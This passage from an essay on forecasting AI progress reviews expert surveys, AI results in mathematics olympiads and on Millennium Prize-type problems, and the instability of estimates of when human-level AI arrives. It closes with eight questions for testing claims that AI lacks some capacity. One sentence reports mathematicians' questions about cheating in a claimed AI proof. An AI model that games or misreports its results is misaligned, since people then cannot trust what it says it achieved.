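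Mathematics produced the largest surprises. According to VentureBeat, respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its system had solved a grand challenge involving the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Fortune (2026) reported that some mathematicians raised questions about cheating. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Alpöge guided that proof, so it may not strictly meet the 2023 question's requirement of a solution without further human input.

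AI systems had also succeeded in the easier contests by then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got full marks a year later.

Experts were too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics and too hopeful about its progress in Angry Birds. In the 2022 survey, the order in which they expected AI to reach milestones correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. Anyone who says that one particular missing capacity will hold AI back is also ranking problems by difficulty, which experts have done badly.

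Their forecasts for human-level AI are even less stable. In the 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 when asked about all tasks, but by 2116 when asked about all occupations. Before the question about occupations, they had to name a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest case may have pushed their dates back, but Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap.

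Accurate short-range forecasts do not show whose long-range view is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later.

### Questions for any missing ingredient

The record is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that training can never produce a capacity. It is a much weaker guide to when a capacity that is still missing will arrive. For that, the details of the claim matter more than the count, and these questions help to bring them out:

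1. Is the missing thing a capacity, a component or a way of building the system?
2. What result, by what date, would show that the claim was wrong? Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise for anyone to judge.
3. May the system use tools and stored notes? The answer can turn a failure into a near-perfect score.
4. How long has the problem lasted, and how hard have people worked on it? Forgetting has resisted decades of research, whereas a low score on a new test may reflect only a lack of practice.
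5. Does solving it take more of the same work or a new idea? Nobody can date a new idea with much confidence, though AI systems that do research may find one sooner.
6. Could a system do the job in some other way? If so, the ingredient may be important to human minds without holding AI back.
7. If several things are missing, would one advance supply them all? A forecaster who multiplies their probabilities is assuming that it would not.
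8. What did the same person say was missing five years ago, and what happened to it?
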